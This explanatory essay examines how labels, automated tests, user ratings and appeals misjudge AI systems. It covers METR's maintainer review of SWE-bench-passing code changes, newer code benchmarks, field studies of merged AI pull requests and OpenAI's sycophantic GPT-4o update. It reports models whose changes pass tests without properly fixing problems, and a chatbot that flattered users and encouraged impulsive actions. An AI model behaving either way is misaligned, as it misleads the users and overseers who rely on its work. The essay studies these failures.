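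Several participants said they accepted the label when they were unsure. When eight of the ten impossible sentences had the wrong label, people accepted 67% of the ten labels. Papenmeier and colleagues compare this with the 20% of labels that were right. But about half of the crowd workers had chosen the wrong product for such sentences without seeing any label, so we would expect people to accept about 50% anyway. When eight of the difficult sentences had the wrong label, people accepted 58% of the labels, and by the same reasoning we would expect about 35%. Seeing a label therefore seems to have raised acceptance by around 20 percentage points.

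Labels from annotators who don't see the system's answer may therefore overstate how often users will object on ambiguous items. But participants in this experiment lost nothing by accepting a jacket as a laptop. Someone whose comment a platform has removed may be much less willing to accept a doubtful decision.

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest weighting each item by how much a mistake on it lowers perceived accuracy. They also warn that training a system to maximise perceived accuracy could lead users to trust it too much. Such a system would do best by making mistakes that people can't spot, and on a medical scan those could be the most dangerous.

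People's judgements of a system also depend on the kind of mistake it makes. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a study of a tool that found meeting requests in emails. People thought the version designed to avoid missing requests was more accurate than the version designed to avoid false alarms. The cause here is a missing criterion, because accuracy does not account for how much more one kind of error bothers people than the other.

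### Code that passes its tests

Software projects provide a more realistic test, because somebody has to decide whether to accept each piece of work. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request". A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, may ask for revisions before merging the change into the project's code.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI model writes a change to fix each problem, and the change counts as a success if it passes automated tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. In this study, Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush asked four active maintainers whether they would merge such changes. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These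 three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The per-model counts add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests, and the remaining 31 appear to be the failed changes that maintainers reviewed in a pilot and a later check. Those failed changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of them. The main analysis therefore assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests.

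Maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being ready to merge. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

On average, the models' benchmark scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of problems for which maintainers would have merged the change. METR then divided the maintainers' figures by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human-written changes, so that a model accepted as often as humans would score 100%. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

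The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that maintainers would have merged the changes for about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the changes that passed. The adjustment lowers this to about 42%, which METR's summary describes as "roughly half".

### Why maintainers rejected the changes

Maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, for breaking other code or for not solving the problem. METR shows the reasons in a chart and describes how they differed between models:

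- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly solving the problem.
- With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from not passing the tests to poor code quality alone, while the share that maintainers accepted hardly rose.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.
- GPT-5 had substantially worse code quality than the Anthropic models.

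Maintainers reject some passing changes for poor quality because the tests check what code does, not how well it is written. Other changes pass without fixing the problem because the tests are incomplete and miss failures they were meant to detect. Asking more maintainers would not fix either gap in the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were nearly ready. When METR counted every change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

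The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since a single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, we can't tell whether the project has stricter standards or that person does.

### Does dividing by 68% correct for inconsistent reviewers?

METR adjusted the results because maintainers' decisions can be "noisy". The division would give the right answer if all 47 human changes deserved merging, if maintainers mistakenly rejected 32% of good changes regardless of who wrote them, and if they never accepted a bad one. The last assumption is doubtful, since reviewers who reject that many good changes would surely also accept some bad ones.

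Let s be the share of test-passing AI changes that deserve merging, and a the chance that a maintainer accepts a change that doesn't. The share they accept is then:

accepted = 0.68 × s + a × (1 − s)

The maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Solving for s gives quite different results depending on a.

| Assumption about the maintainers | Test-passing changes that deserve merging | Gap from the benchmark score |
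|---|---|---|
| They never accept a bad change (METR's adjustment) | 58% | 24 points |
| They accept 10% of bad changes | 51% | 28 points |
| They accept 32% of bad changes | 21% | 46 points |
| They make no mistakes and have stricter standards than the original reviewers | 40% | 35 points |

The third row assumes that mistakes are equally common in both directions, as Gordon and colleagues' correction for slips does. The last row assumes that the maintainers sincerely disagree with the people who merged the human changes. Dividing by 0.68 would then be wrong, because there would be no inconsistency to correct.

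The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put METR's adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. The study's error ranges don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since their projects had already merged them. If that made the maintainers more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjustment is too small.

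METR could have measured each maintainer's inconsistency directly by showing them some changes twice. It divided the changes between the two scikit-learn maintainers, but could have given both the same changes to find out whether their standards differed.

Dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by the rate for human changes is easier to defend as a comparison with human work. Maintainers accepted AI changes that passed the tests about 58% as often as the human changes. METR points out that the comparison is still uneven because human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, while the models had only one attempt. But METR helped the models by deleting leftover debugging files and telling maintainers to ignore missing tests.

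None of these alternatives removes the gap, but they show that its size depends on whether the maintainers were inconsistent or had settled standards of their own. The same ambiguity arises when annotators label each item only once.

### The trend over time

METR's evidence about the rate of progress is weaker. The adjusted share of changes that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than the benchmark scores (standard error 5.5), which is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). For scikit-learn, the adjusted share rose faster than the benchmark scores.

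METR's upward trend line for the maintainers' decisions is based on only five models, so one unusual result can change its slope. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the upward trend. METR itself calls the evidence for a slower rate of improvement only suggestive.

The researchers also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Most of the benchmark's problems fall within a narrow range of lengths, so these estimates rely on extrapolation.

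METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally run, and some of the problems were old. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for current systems.

SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its value as a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests that accompany a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

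### Putting reviewers' criteria into the benchmark

The closest follow-ups to METR's study built such criteria into new benchmarks instead of repeating the blind review. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring tasks, in which a programmer reorganises code without changing what it does. Each of its eight reference models would have passed 60–80% of these tasks on tests alone, but scores were far lower when the benchmark also applied professional code-review standards. The strongest models differed from the open ones in how maintainable their code was and whether they had cleaned up after their changes. This supports METR's finding with newer models and another kind of task.

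*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger attempt by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as "blockers", meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, including those for style and readability.

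In one task, the model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning but printed the other lines directly. The program behaved correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criteria because if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

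In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures are out of date, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

FrontierCode measures things that SWE-bench Verified leaves out, but each project's developer still decides what counts as mergeable, and those decisions in effect become a new gold label. Other researchers and developers reviewed the tasks, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would have made the same decisions. METR's 68% suggests that such disagreement could be considerable.

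### When developers merge their own changes

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied real decisions, whereas the maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical ones about old problems. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. The suspension worked like an experiment because an outside decision changed the model while the same people kept working on their projects.

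Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to account for changes that affected everyone. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 points higher, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied five upgrades to newer models. On average the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although benchmark scores rose by 5 to 18 points for the upgrades that had scores available.

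The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before they upgraded, developers were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the requests had no approval from anyone else. A better model could write cleaner code or save its user an hour without changing the merge rate.

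The number of pull requests merged per week is a better test because it has no upper limit. After an upgrade, it rose by 2.4% relative to the number for developers who didn't switch, with a range from −4.9% to +10.2%. That rules out a large immediate increase but not a modest one. The number also doesn't measure whether the changes were better or took less effort. The analysis of individual models covers only pull requests whose description names the model, which are about 1% of the merged pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

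Hua suggests that developers mostly give models tasks that the older models could already do. If so, the benchmark may correctly measure a greater ability that people rarely use, and the gap comes from the choice of tasks rather than from disagreement over whether the tasks were done well.

Acceptance rates also depend on who decides. Hua's developers merged nearly everything, while METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that GitHub projects merged 71% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests, but only 43% of those by the coding agent Copilot. The tasks and models differ too much for these figures to rank the systems. Work can also be rejected for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 proposed fixes, links rejections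 and delays to timing and workflow as well as to failed tests and incomplete solutions.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

People can accept work that a measurement would show to be faulty. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 approved and merged changes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster. At the main workload, 18 did so, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down, which timing the program would have revealed. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the problem had gone away.

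Other problems appear only after a change has been in use. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged AI changes and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The AI changes had 1.62 times the odds of later needing a fix. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of AI changes would. There was little sign at the time of merging which changes would need fixing, so a stricter reviewer might not have caught them.

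Field studies can follow the consequences of code changes for months, which a labelling experiment can't do. But developers choose which tasks to give an AI, so the AI's changes may have been harder or easier than the human ones. Comparing changes within the same project removes some of these differences, but not all.

### A chatbot update that users seemed to like

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

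The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and chose to release the new version because of the positive signals from users.

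OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

User feedback had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and people can like answers that encourage bad decisions.

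The main cause was therefore a missing criterion, namely whether the advice was good for users. OpenAI could not have learned this by collecting more clicks or by keeping each person's clicks separate. Disagreement among users may also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default "can't capture every preference". But giving users different defaults would not have solved the problem for somebody who wanted flattery and was harmed by it.

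OpenAI's account gives no figures for the A/B test, the uneasy testers or the complaints. It also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one would have been a poor reason to stop it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, observes that working out what is wrong with a strange model can be very hard, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

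A vague warning can still be a good reason to look further. Testers who felt that something was off could have collected examples, and OpenAI could have built a test from them before the release. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback, though these volunteers may differ from people who turn to a chatbot in distress.

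### Appeals, complaints and the people who stay silent

Appeals and complaints come from people with a stake in a decision, and they can reveal objections that no researcher thought to ask about. But they are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong, because most people never complain.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal one in five of the wrongful removals and one in fifty of the correct ones.

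| Removed comments | Number | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Rightly removed | 900 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 38 | 20 |

Only 10% of the platform's 1,000 removals were wrong, but more than half of the appeals succeed. Successful appeals amount to 2% of removals, a figure that makes the system look more accurate than it is. If the platform hides the appeal form and people appeal half as often, the number of successful appeals will fall from 20 to 10, even though the removal decisions are no more accurate.

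The table assumes that the platform judges every appeal correctly. When people disagree about a comment, as in the Reddit disputes that Alipour and colleagues studied, the outcome may depend on who hears the appeal. A successful appeal can therefore mean that the original decision was wrong, or only that a second moderator had a different opinion. A wrong removal that nobody challenges looks the same in the logs as a correct one.

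Appeals also don't reveal when a platform has left up a comment it should have removed. If comment B stays up, the four people who found it toxic have no removal to appeal against. They may be able to report it, but some will leave the site instead, and later feedback will be more favourable without them.

Controlled experiments can also be skewed by who declines to take part. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably included the people who benefited most, so the experiment was likely to underestimate the benefit. An appeals log, by contrast, can make a system look better than it is when people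 who have given up on a platform stop complaining.

A platform can find mistakes affecting people who don't complain by auditing a random sample of its decisions. If 10% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 200 removals would estimate that share with a standard error of about two percentage points, however few people appeal. The audit should also cover comments the platform left up. To distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion, it needs several reviewers per comment, including members of the groups affected.

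If reviewers can answer only "toxic" or "not toxic", their answers will leave out the same things as the original score. METR's maintainers could reject a change that passed every test and explain in their own words what was wrong with it. Auditors could likewise ask people whether they would accept the decision, and why.
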